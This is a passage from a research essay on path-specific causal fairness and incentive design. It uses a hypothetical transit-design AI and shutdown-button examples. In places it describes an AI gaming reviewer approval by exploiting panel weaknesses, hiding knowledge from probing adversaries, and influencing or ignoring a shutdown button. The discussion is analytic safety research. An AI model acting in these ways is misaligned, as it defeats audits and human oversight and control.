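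Suppose for simplicity that the refit only sets the two forbidden coefficients to zero, though a real refit would adjust the others too. For a woman with two years of earlier study, the average T is 12, the average C is 2 − 1 + 6 = 7, and the predicted rating is 5 + 2 + 12 + 14 = 33. Every woman with two years of study gets 33, however well she did on the test. Every man with two years gets 35, and the gap of 2 is the permitted effect.

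Chiappa and Gillam keep the individual's information by correcting it. Take a woman with Q = 2, T = 13 and C = 8.5. Without correction, the model predicts a rating of 34. Their method has three steps:

1. Work out her background factors. The model expects T = 10 for a woman with two years of study, so ε_T = 3. Given her test score it expects C = 7.5, so ε_C = 1.
2. Recompute her mediators with A at its baseline on the forbidden arrows only. Her corrected test score is 10 + 2 + 3 = 15, and her corrected number of courses is 2 − 1 + 7.5 + 1 = 9.5. The −1 stays because the school permits that arrow.
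3. Predict from the corrected values with the panel's bias removed, which gives 5 + 2 + 15 + 19 = 41.

The correction adds exactly the 7 points that the forbidden routes took away. A weaker applicant shows the difference between the methods.

| Predicted rating for a woman with Q = 2 | T = 13, C = 8.5 | T = 7, C = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 34 | 18 |
| Nabi and Shpitser | 33 | 33 |
| Chiappa and Gillam | 41 | 25 |
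| Every route from A set to the male baseline | 43 | 27 |

Nabi and Shpitser's method discards everything that distinguishes the two women. Chiappa and Gillam point out that the school could not avoid this by averaging over the test alone, because the test's bias has also reduced the number of courses.

They also consider a cancellation like the one in Kilbertus and colleagues. The school could drop the panel's bias, keep the coefficient on C at 2, and give T a coefficient of −1, so that the test's direct influence cancels its influence through courses. The prediction would then depend on C − 0.5T, the part of course-taking that the test does not explain. This removes the bias, but it also removes the test's information about ability, and the gap between the two women shrinks from 16 points to 4.

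Chiappa and Gillam's method discards only the forbidden effect if the equations are correct, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the test actually lowered the scores of half the women by 4 points and didn't affect the other half. The average reduction is still 2 points, so the method adds 2 points to every woman's score. The unaffected women end up with 2 points too many and the others with 2 too few, and the school would mistake the shortfall for lack of ability. For complicated data, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to estimate a hidden variable for each mediator that needs correcting. During training, they penalise the networks if the hidden variable is distributed differently for men and women.

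In the transit case, averaging over all possible logs would throw away the record of engineering faults along with the reviewers' taste. Correcting the log would keep the record of faults, but the developers would need an equation for the log like the one for the test score, which nobody has.

### One definition for many rules

The rules so far differ in which routes they forbid and in whether they protect individuals or only groups on average. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, combine them in a single definition called path-specific counterfactual fairness, or PC-fairness. Let π be a set of routes and o a set of known facts about a person or group. The effect of changing the attribute from a₀ to a₁ is

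PCE_π(a₁, a₀ | o) = Pr(Ŷ(a₁ on π, a₀ elsewhere) = y | o) − Pr(Ŷ(a₀) = y | o).

A predictor is fair if this effect is zero, or fair within a tolerance τ if its absolute value is at most τ. When π contains every route, the formula gives the total effect on the population if o is empty, and counterfactual fairness if o contains the person's attribute and other features. The formula also covers cases that Wu and colleagues believed nobody had studied, such as discrimination along indirect routes against one particular person. They also give a method for bounding the effect when the data do not determine it.

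The choice of o, the set of known facts, is easy to overlook. Kusner and colleagues warn that a rule about averages allows a system to discriminate against half the population and in favour of the other half. An AI that designs transit systems could add showpiece stations to some projects because of the log and remove them from others. The log's average effect across projects might then be zero, even though the AI used the log every time. A rule meant to protect the audit of one design therefore has to apply to that design, so o must include its brief and log.

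### What the early experiments found

Nabi and Shpitser predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, using records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial risk score called COMPAS. For illustration, they allowed race to influence the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. When they constrained this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model reduced it further, to 64.0%.

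The results were worse on the Adult dataset, which contains census-style records of 48,842 people and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Nabi and Shpitser forbade the direct influence of sex and its influence through marital status. Before the constraint, the forbidden effect had an odds ratio of 3.16. Forcing it to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex from the data did not reduce accuracy, but it did not remove the forbidden effect.

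Chiappa and Gillam used the same attributes and forbidden routes. Their corrected predictions were 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps and 79.4% after 15,000, by which time the hidden variable for marital status had nearly the same distribution for men and women. With more training, accuracy fell to 74%, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier. By that standard, the 72% from Nabi and Shpitser's method suggests that averaging left almost no information useful for prediction.

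They also altered a Berkeley dataset of 4,526 applicants so that it discriminated directly against women. A predictor that used both the direct influence of sex and department choice was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only department choice was 67.9% accurate. Their method was 67.1% accurate, close to the 67.9% target. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, they removed the direct influence of sex and its influence through savings, housing and checking accounts. By the end of training, this correction had not reduced accuracy.

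In these experiments, the researchers could not check whether the corrected predictions were actually fair, because nobody knows what a woman in the Adult dataset would have earned if sex had affected her income only through the permitted pathways. They therefore measured fairness with the same kind of causal model they had used to impose it.

### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent research still uses these definitions and mostly improves the methods for applying them. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps Nabi and Shpitser's view of discrimination and seeks the most accurate predictor that keeps the forbidden effect within a limit. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives statistical tests for the path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025)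 deals with effects that cannot be determined from the data.

Medical researchers have also used the approach. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) applies it to treatment that depends on pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares a causal diagram that experts drew for heart-failure data with the diagrams that algorithms infer. All of these settings have a modest number of named variables, unlike the case of a language model reading a folder of documents.

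### Who decides which routes are legitimate?

Nabi and Shpitser say only that the choice of legitimate pathways depends on the domain. Sex may legitimately affect hiring through a fitness test for construction work, but not for accounting. In American discrimination law, the doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. It makes an exception for business necessity, so an employer may be able to use a variable that correlates with a protected attribute if it is relevant enough to the job. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) adds that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as a justification.

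Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn business necessity into a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each route or group of routes. A zero means that the route is discriminatory, so the attribute must have no effect on the prediction along it. Earlier methods had the same requirement but said nothing about how strong a permitted effect should be. Plečko and Bareinboim require that along a route marked one, the attribute affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome:

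- route marked 0: effect of A on Ŷ = 0
- route marked 1: effect of A on Ŷ = effect of A on Y

This approach connects two popular statistical standards that are incompatible except in special cases. A list of zeros corresponds to statistical parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the attribute. A list of ones corresponds to predictive parity, which requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. Lists that mix zeros and ones give standards in between.

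Plečko and Bareinboim applied the test to the COMPAS scores. They supposed that a court had allowed racial differences in age and sex to count, but not the direct influence of race or its influence through criminal records. The direct influence of race contributed 6 percentage points to the gap in scores between non-white and white defendants, criminal records contributed 7.7, and age and sex contributed 3.8. The scores failed because the first two contributions had to be zero. The contribution of age and sex had to match their contribution to the gap in actual reoffending, which was 3.2 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

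If the court had instead accepted criminal records as a business necessity, their contribution would have had to match the 5.1 points found in actual reoffending. Nabi and Shpitser, using data from the same county, had allowed the route through prior convictions that Plečko and Bareinboim's imaginary court forbade. Both choices were illustrations, and no amount of data from Broward County could show which was right.

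The matching rule needs refinement when a system uses scores to make yes-or-no decisions, because a cut-off can turn a small difference in estimated risk into the difference between release and detention. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Under weak business necessity, the score may reflect the real disparity, but the cut-off may not add to it. Strong business necessity does not limit how much the cut-off adds.

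It may also be impossible to satisfy every entry on the list. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), which states similar demands in terms of derivatives, finds that it is not always possible to block one route completely while preserving another exactly. Plečko and Bareinboim, by contrast, prove that a suitable predictor exists for any list in their standard diagram, where they measure average effects along broad groups of routes. In the transit case, it is also unclear what the permitted effect should match, because developers, unlike a court with records of who reoffended, have no record of the design that the reviewers would have wanted on reflection.

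*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes two positions on what makes a route from a protected attribute to a decision unfair. On the first, a route is unfair only if something along it is morally objectionable, as when income reflects racist hiring. On the second, any influence of the protected attribute on the decision is at least a reason to call the route unfair. People who hold the second position may reject sorting routes into permitted and forbidden ones, because they see permitting a route as excusing unfairness.

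According to *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which routes are admissible. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues that causal methods move moral judgement into analysts' choices about which mechanisms to draw, how to interpret the variables and which routes to permit. Expertise in causal inference does not qualify analysts to make all these choices alone, and the paper also includes a role for auditors, domain experts, legal authorities and the people affected. In discrimination cases, legislators and courts have at least settled which attributes need protection. Nobody has done this for the taste of a transit reviewer, so the developers, who want to use the AI, would have to choose both the protected fact and the permitted routes.

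## Does blocking a pathway stop a system knowing a fact, or only using it?

An AI may still know a protected fact even if it exactly obeys its developers' rule about the routes by which that fact may act. Anyone who reads the AI's designs may also be able to work the fact out. A pathway rule limits how much a fact can change the output by a given route, but not how much information the AI or its output holds about the fact.

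### Revealing a fact without responding to it

A city tosses a fair coin, C, to decide whether its next station goes downtown (C = 1) or in the suburbs (C = 0). The downtown panel favours showpiece stations and the suburban panel favours plain service, so R = C. In this version the AI gets no brief or log, only a photograph of the site, X, which matches C with probability 0.9 because some downtown sites look suburban and vice versa. The AI proposes a showpiece whenever the photograph looks like downtown, so D = X.

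The causal diagram has the arrows C → R and C → X → D, and no route leads from R to D. If the mayor replaced the downtown panel with admirers of plain service, which is the intervention do(R = 0), the photograph and the design would stay the same. Every path-specific effect of R on D is therefore zero. Yet anyone who sees the design can guess the panel's taste correctly nine times out of ten. Before seeing it, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about R. Afterwards the uncertainty is

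−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the design reveals about 0.53 bits.

The example only works because the coin is a common cause of the taste and the photograph. Without common causes, observing R = 1 and setting R = 1 have the same consequences for the design, so a design that never changes under intervention can't differ between panels either. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves a result of this kind for graduate admissions. If sex shares no hidden cause with the other variables, counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity, meaning equal admission rates for men and women. (A common cause that nobody records also biases estimates of causal effects, which is a separate problem.)

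It isn't obvious that the developers should object to the AI in this example, because downtown stations may need to be grander for reasons unrelated to the panel. To stop the leak, the developers would have to take away the photograph, which would extend whole-variable exclusion to things that the reviewers' taste does not affect.

### Disclosure along a permitted route

If we restore the brief and the reviewers state their taste in it outright, then B = R, and an AI that reads the brief knows R with certainty, however thoroughly the developers have blocked the log. It can also use this knowledge in ways nobody intended. For example, it might infer that reviewers who ask for showpieces will look at the station halls and not at the timetable, and so put less work into the timetable. The rule permits this influence because it travels along R → B → D, a path the AI can also use to serve the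 reviewers.

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in hiring. A model is trained to predict human scores of job applicants, and its only input is whether an applicant's degree is in maths or statistics. The human reviewers value both degrees equally, at 5 points, but unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians, so the most accurate model gives mathematicians 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4. An employer might permit the route from gender through degree, since degree is a reasonable criterion. That route has no effect on the human scores, but in the model's scores it puts women 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 points below men on average, because the model uses degree as a stand-in for gender.

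Ashurst and colleagues measure this with the path-specific introduced effect, which is the size of the path's effect on the prediction minus the size of its effect on the real outcome, here 0.72 − 0. They warn that methods that suppress a forbidden path, including those of Nabi and Shpitser and of Chiappa and Gillam, may move its effect onto a permitted one. Plečko and Bareinboim's requirement that permitted effects match the real ones would reveal this problem in hiring, but the transit developers have no real effect to match.

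Giving the hiring model access to gender would help, as with the car insurer that had to know a driver's race, because the model would then learn the bonus for men separately and the employer could delete it. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, with common training losses such as squared error, an optimal predictor given the sensitive attribute has no incentive to make the gap between group averages larger than it is in the training labels. Individuals can still lose out. In an example about a music test that is less accurate for women, giving the model access to gender raises the predicted chance of success from 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the test, but lowers it from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed.

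### When does an AI have a reason to respond?

So far the examples have stipulated what the AI does, but developers would like to predict it from the task before training. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams that also mark the agent's decision and its reward. A policy is a rule for choosing decisions from observations. It responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision for some setting of the background factors. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

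An earlier paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), gives the graphical test in its plainest form. A diagram allows a response incentive on X exactly when three conditions hold:

1. A directed path leads from X to something the agent observes, W.
2. A directed path leads from the decision to the reward.
3. W could still carry information about the reward once the agent has taken its decision and its other observations into account.

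Carey and colleagues illustrate the test with a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and who cares about students' test results. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive because it affects attendance and the lecturer knows it. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper have no response incentive because they are irrelevant to the decision, and student illness has none because the lecturer can't know about it in advance. If a diagram passes the test, every optimal policy responds to X in at least one model compatible with that diagram, but the particular numbers in another model may remove the incentive.

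Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive if and only if all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. Both properties depend on whether changing the attribute would change the decision. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and so their grade, while gender affects nothing relevant. The model could discriminate by either attribute, but only responding to race makes its predictions more accurate. Removing high school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

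They contrast this with the value of information, which is positive if the agent could earn more reward by observing a variable before deciding. When the model has the applicant's high school as an input, adding race would not increase its reward, yet its predictions already respond to race through the school. Once the university hides the school, adding race would increase the model's reward, but its predictions no longer respond to race. So the value of observing a fact does not show whether that fact already influences an AI's decisions.

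In the coin example, suppose the AI earns reward only when the panel approves, and the panel approves only designs that suit its taste. The best policy is D = X, because the photograph is the best available clue to what the panel likes. The AI guesses the reviewers' taste to please them, and it gains approval 90% of the time. But no path leads from R to D, so R has no response incentive, and an analyst who checked only for response incentives would find nothing wrong.

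Everitt and colleagues left a path-specific version of the response incentive test to future work. They gave no explicit reason, but they noted that Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser had already shown how to choose policies under path-specific constraints for a decision-maker that remembers all past events. The response incentive test does not need that assumption about memory. A path-specific test now exists for predictors trained on labelled data. Ashurst and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive for an introduced effect along a chosen set of routes exactly when one of those routes runs from the sensitive attribute through a feature that could help an optimal predictor. If the chosen routes lead only to the prediction and not to the real outcome, there is no effect on the outcome to subtract, and the test comes close to a response incentive for particular routes. It covers predictors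 but not agents that act on the world.

In the transit case with both documents, an AI rewarded for approval has a reason to use what both the brief and the log reveal about the reviewers' taste. If the brief states the taste exactly, an optimal policy can ignore the log. If developers then blocked the log, the AI could still win as much approval by using the brief.

### Rules about information

If the developers want the AI to be ignorant of the reviewers' taste, they could limit information directly. The simplest rule caps the mutual information between the design and the reviewers' taste, I(D; R), at a small number of bits. This would forbid the design based on the photograph, but it would also forbid the AI from following a brief that expresses the reviewers' taste, which is the same problem that whole-variable exclusion has.

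A cap on mutual information also misses some uses of a fact. Let U be a second fair coin, and let the AI build a showpiece when R and U agree and a plain station when they differ. Someone who sees the design but not U learns nothing about R, so the mutual information between the design and R is zero. Yet changing R, the panel's taste, while U stays the same would change the design every time.

Fairness researchers disagree about how far causal and statistical rules coincide. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that they had confused a mathematical construct with a real background cause.

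In a simplified version of Silva's counterexample, each applicant has two possible test scores, the one she would get as a woman and the one she would get as a man. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A prediction equal to the actual score satisfies statistical parity, because scores have the same distribution in both groups. If ρ = 1, a woman who scores 1 would also have scored 1 as a man, so the prediction is counterfactually fair, but if ρ = −1, she would have scored −1 as a man, so it is not. No experiment can reveal ρ, because nobody sees both scores for the same person.

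Silva seems right that the equivalence fails in general, though it can hold in particular settings. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) works out which statistical criterion, if any, matches counterfactual fairness for a given causal diagram. For instance, statistical parity matches it when the data contain measurement error. An auditor who can only measure associations could use such a result, but would need the diagram to know which association to measure.

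For the transit AI, a better rule of this type would cap how much the design reveals about taste beyond what the brief reveals, written I(D; R | B). The AI could then follow the brief freely. But suppose B = L = R, and the AI ignores the brief and copies the log, so D = L. Anyone who has read the brief already knows R, so the design reveals nothing more and the AI satisfies the rule. Yet if the developers kept the brief and swapped the log, the design would change. The pathway rule is therefore stricter in this case, and it correctly identifies the log as the document the AI used.

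Mutual information also ignores the effort needed to extract a fact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. With unlimited computation, a reader could recover the enemy's plans from them, so in Shannon's theory the coded text is as informative as the plain text. For any real reader it is close to useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class V of predictors that an observer is able to run:

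I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error, measured as log loss, that any predictor in V can achieve, with or without X. Ordinary processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as happens when someone decodes a message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to neural networks, whose representations may hold a lot of total information about a fact in a form that a simple predictor can't use.

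This is a more realistic account of what it means for a machine to know something, but it also makes a limit on knowledge depend on the observer. A log that passes the test against today's classifiers may still let a more capable AI work out exactly how its reviewers judge.

### Forbidding the use

Noninterference, a long-standing rule in computer security introduced by Goguen and Meseguer, requires that a system look the same to untrusted users whatever its secret inputs are. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), Tschantz, Datta and colleagues prove that a system violates noninterference exactly when the secret inputs can have a causal effect on what those users see while the other inputs stay fixed. They use this result to justify experiments on websites whose code outsiders can't read, such as changing one detail of a made-up visitor and checking whether the advertisements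 change. Swapping the transit AI's log is the same kind of experiment. Tschantz and colleagues also mention two older definitions, by McLean and by Mowbray, under which information flow without a causal link is not a security violation. The coin example would not be a violation under those definitions.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues open *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) with the example of Target, a retailer criticized in 2012 for predicting from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and sending those customers advertisements for baby products. A shop can't avoid holding its own sales records, and pregnancy can be inferred from them. Datta and colleagues therefore require a system only to "simulate ignorance". It must either not infer the protected fact or not let the inference affect its decisions.

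Under this definition, a program uses a proxy for the protected fact if it computes an intermediate result that is strongly associated with that fact and influences the output. This catches a shop that hides its targeting of pregnant customers by also advertising baby products to customers who are not pregnant but rarely look at advertisements. The extra advertisements remove the association between pregnancy and advertising, but the program still contains the step that detects pregnancy. The definition would also catch the coin example, where the photograph's strength as a proxy for taste is 0.53 / 1.47, or about 0.36, and its influence on the design is 0.5, both on scales from 0 to 1.

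Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four seemingly reasonable conditions. One condition is that a program that uses an input should still count as using it when the input is replaced with a calculation that perfectly predicts it. When that calculation merges with the rest of the function, the proxy's influence may cancel out, so an auditor has to examine how the program is built. Datta and colleagues did this for decision trees, linear models and random forests on four real datasets. In a simulated financial service, they found more proxy uses than a procedure that only removed suspicious inputs. Their method assumes that the operator is not trying to evade it.

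Since some proxy uses are acceptable, they leave the final verdict to a human judge, called a normative oracle. In the coin example, the function D = X is the same whether the photograph affects the design because showpieces suit downtown or because they please the panel, so the judge would have to decide which reason applies.

### Keeping people secret from a capable system

Paul Christiano, who doubted that epistemic exclusion deserved attention, has also argued against hiding information about people. He worries that a model trained to answer questions honestly may instead learn to predict what a human would say. Hiding facts about humans and the training process might make that strategy harder to learn than honesty, but Christiano thinks this probably won't work. Objects made by people reveal how people think, and a model can reuse whatever it picks up. Training it to answer people's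 questions may itself give it enough information to infer how they see the world. He distrusts any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner, and he prefers methods that would work even if the AI understood humans and its own training well. He concedes that hiding information defeats some of his arguments that the problem is hard, and he might return to it if other approaches failed.

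This objection is less of a problem for a pathway rule than for secrecy, because an AI could know everything about its reviewers and still follow the rule. Developers don't have to keep the fact hidden, but they face the difficulty of making the AI comply.

An information rule is also harder to apply to facts about people in general, because mutual information is defined over a distribution. Reviewers' tastes have one, since there are many panels, but human nature does not vary between training runs. Nobody can train the system many times in worlds where people are different and measure how its internal states change. Developers might instead train an adversary to extract facts about humans from the AI. But the adversary could learn those facts for itself, so its success would not show that the AI knew them. If developers limit the adversary's time or computing power to prevent this, the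 AI may be able to hide what it knows.

A pathway rule compares only two settings of the fact, so it needs no probabilities, but the alternative setting must be meaningful. The developers can imagine the log a different panel would have left, but have little idea what log a different human species would have left.

Facts that a system can work out by reasoning alone are even harder to restrict. Whether 333 is prime has no causes and no alternative value, so developers can't intervene on it, and its mutual information with anything is zero. Mutual information treats a reasoner as if it already knew every logical consequence of its data. Another approach is to measure how much the result of one computation would improve a good predictor's guess about another. An overseer could then veto any computation whose result would reveal too much about the human reviewers.

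The idea has serious faults. A veto reveals that the forbidden computation was informative. If the predictor can already simulate the reviewers, no result improves its guess, so the overseer approves everything. Results that were harmless when the overseer approved them can become informative once the system has had more time to think about them. And searching for any design that people will find useful yields information about what people will approve.

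### Does a ban on use protect the audit?

The audit argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* concerns how much an approval should raise the probability that a design is good. To see whether a pathway rule helps, suppose that half of all designs are good. Review panels approve every good design, and any bad design whose style matches their taste. Half the panels favour showpieces, and style is unrelated to quality.

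| What determines the style | Bad designs approved | Chance that an approved design is good | Does a ban on the log route allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to taste | 50% | 67% | Yes |
| The photograph | 90% | 53% | Yes |
| A brief that states the taste | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| A log that records the taste | 100% | 50% | No |

The ban doesn't restore the audit's independence. With the photograph, the reviewers' approval provides almost no evidence, even though their taste has no causal effect on the design. With the brief, approval provides none, even though the AI has done what the reviewers asked. The developers can at least anticipate this loss. Reviewers who are lenient towards their own style need colleagues with different preferences, whoever designs the station.

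A pathway rule is more effective against weaknesses that the reviewers don't announce. Let W be 1 if nobody on the panel checks the transfer times and 0 if somebody does. W affects the log of past verdicts but not the brief. If the AI has no other source of information about W, every route from W to the design passes through the log. If the developers block that route with W = 0 as the baseline, the AI must design as though somebody will check the transfer times. It can still read the log's record of engineering faults and even work out that nobody checks. If the weakness would have raised the approval rate for bad designs from 20% to 90%, as in the earlier calculation about audits, an approved design remains good with probability 82% instead of 50%.

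Here the developers would be content to forbid W from influencing the design by any route, so separating the reviewers' weaknesses from their taste helps them more than separating the routes. If the log contains both W and the engineering faults, they still need a rule about what the AI may use. The assumption that the AI can learn W only from the log is fragile, because a system trained on human text could guess that tired committees seldom check transfer times, and blocking the log would not affect that guess.

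## Can an agent be trained to ignore one channel of influence?

A ban on knowledge restricts how a fact can influence an AI's decision. Since 2016, safety researchers have also tried to restrict how an AI's decision can influence its reward. Suppose the transit AI writes a presentation to go with its design. The presentation can win approval by explaining the design or by changing what the reviewers like, and the developers want to reward only the explanation. Here the AI's output influences the reviewers' taste, which is the reverse of the knowledge problem.

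The definition of a path-specific effect applies here with little change. Developers still draw a diagram and choose which arrows may transmit a change, but the change is now in the AI's action, so the baseline is a default action. However, this method does not keep the AI ignorant, because an AI that gains nothing by changing its reviewers' taste can still find out what their taste is and cater to it. The problems of restricting knowledge and restricting influence overlap when an AI uses a forbidden fact because doing so increases its later reward. Developers can then remove that incentive by cutting the path from the use of the fact to the reward, without having to hide the fact.

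### Ignoring a shutdown button

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor worked out a rule, based on an idea of Chris Olah's, for maximising a quantity while ignoring any effect through a chosen channel. For example, an AI might seek a high reward signal but ignore the program that computes the signal, so that it has no reason to rewrite the program. Let A be the AI's action, B the channel it should ignore, C the outcome, and U(C) the value of that outcome to the AI. The rule scores one probability distribution over actions, d′, against another, d:

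v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

In the calculation, one action, A, determines only the channel B, and a second action, A′, determines the outcome given that value of B. A distribution d is optimal if, when A is drawn from d, drawing A′ from any other distribution d′ scores no higher than drawing it from d. The AI therefore treats B as fixed by its normal behavior and does whatever is best given B.

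Often no single action satisfies this condition. In a simplified version of Taylor's example, an AI can either shut down or make ten paperclips, and a human presses a shutdown button if it makes paperclips. Without a press, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips. After a press, its utility is 10 for shutting down and 0 for making paperclips. If the AI always makes paperclips, the human always presses the button, and given the press, the AI would do better to shut down. If it always shuts down, the human never presses, and given no press, it would do better to make paperclips. So the AI has to randomise. If it makes paperclips with probability p, its expected utility is 10(1 − p) for making paperclips and 10p for shutting down, and these are equal at p = 1/2. Taylor showed that a solution always exists, using a theorem that also guarantees equilibria in games.

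The solution can give the AI much less utility than it expects. In this example, the AI expects a utility of 5 but always gets 0, because the human presses the button exactly when the AI makes paperclips. In a ten-step game in which the human presses the button after the eighth paperclip, a reader of Taylor's proposal found a policy with an expected utility of 50/9 (about 5.6) but an actual utility of 10/9 (about 1.1).

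Another objection is that Taylor's rule can make an AI ignore warning signs. Suppose an AI sees a fair coin land and then makes either a staple or a paperclip. Afterwards, somebody presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and every other combination is worth 0. The sensible policy is to make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, which averages 2.5. But in its calculation, Taylor's rule draws the button's state separately from the coin, so the AI makes paperclips every time and averages 1.5.

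Even if the coin matters only through the button, the AI shouldn't necessarily ignore the coin. The developers wanted an AI that doesn't influence the button, but they would still like it to notice when somebody is about to press it. An AI that sees its operators preparing to shut it down could infer that its goal is wrong and start limiting the damage.

Stuart Armstrong's alternative, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, drops the requirement that the two distributions agree. The AI optimises its own distribution over actions, Q, but predicts the channel from a separate distribution that nobody optimises. It maximises

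Σ Q(a) P(b | e) P(c | a, b, e) U(c),

summed over actions a, channel values b and outcomes c, where e is the background evidence. In the diagram, this amounts to cutting the arrow from A to B. The AI no longer needs to randomise, because its choice has no effect on the predicted B.

Taylor replied that the prediction might then have little to do with reality. Suppose the separate distribution consists of random actions, which would never lead anyone to press a shutdown button. The AI would be confident that nobody would press it and would not look at the button. In a variant, the AI bases its prediction on everything it has done so far, but not on the action it is considering. It would then start watching the button after doing something likely to provoke a press. But it might also modify itself in advance so that its predictions could no longer change.

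Three years later, a reader found a loophole. The AI buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. Armstrong's formula keeps the probability of a press at P(b | e) whatever the AI arranges, but if the button is not pressed, the ticket must have won, so the AI counts on a jackpot. This happens because the formula treats the button's state as an observation, which carries information about the ticket. Taylor's rule instead sets the button's state by intervention, so the state gives no information about whether the ticket won.

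*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls Taylor's approach causal indifference and compares it with utility indifference, an older proposal that gives an AI a compensating reward when it receives a shutdown instruction. Both remove the incentive to influence the instruction. Causal indifference also gives the AI a reason to be ready to obey, and to avoid building helper systems that would keep running after it shut down. But it gives the AI no reason to keep the human properly informed, so she might fail to order a shutdown because she doesn't know anything is wrong.

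### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the idea to agents that act many times in a changing environment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are a possible example, since it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all. A market price can be delicate because the law may forbid a trading system from moving it on purpose. The program that computes an agent's reward can also be delicate, because a tampered program might no longer penalize the tampering.

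The aim is to leave the agent without an instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, so that influencing it is not a means to higher reward. Everitt and colleagues had defined this incentive with a thought experiment. Keep the agent's best decision in place, but give a variable X the value it would have had under some other action. If the expected reward changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. A causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. (A response incentive depends instead on a path from X into the decision.)

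To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts only the part of an action's effect on reward that travels along chosen routes. Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. Apart from a constant, the objective is

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

the expected total reward if the agent takes action a but the delicate state develops as it would have under ā. This has the same form as the natural direct effect, with Z as the mediator. In the transit case, the AI would earn the approval its presentation would win from reviewers whose taste had developed as if they had seen a plain one.

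For an agent that acts repeatedly, the designers assume a policy for its later actions. They also block the arrows into Z from the rest of the environment, because otherwise an action could affect Z indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z, because it is optimal in a model with no path from its action to Z. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot measure these effects without further assumptions, but a simulator can compute them.

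The designers also need an estimate of Z(ā), and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one:

- **Policy baseline:** choose a default policy that the designers trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. This is the most principled method but needs a good simulator.
- **State baseline:** write down a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself.
- **Fixed state:** assume that the delicate state stays as it is now.

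With any of these methods, the estimate must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

The choice of baseline changes what the agent does in the coin problem. If the coin has landed heads, a policy baseline that starts from the current situation includes the coming press, and the agent makes paperclips. A fixed-state baseline assumes that the button will stay up, so the agent makes staples whatever the coin shows.

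### Barging and recommending

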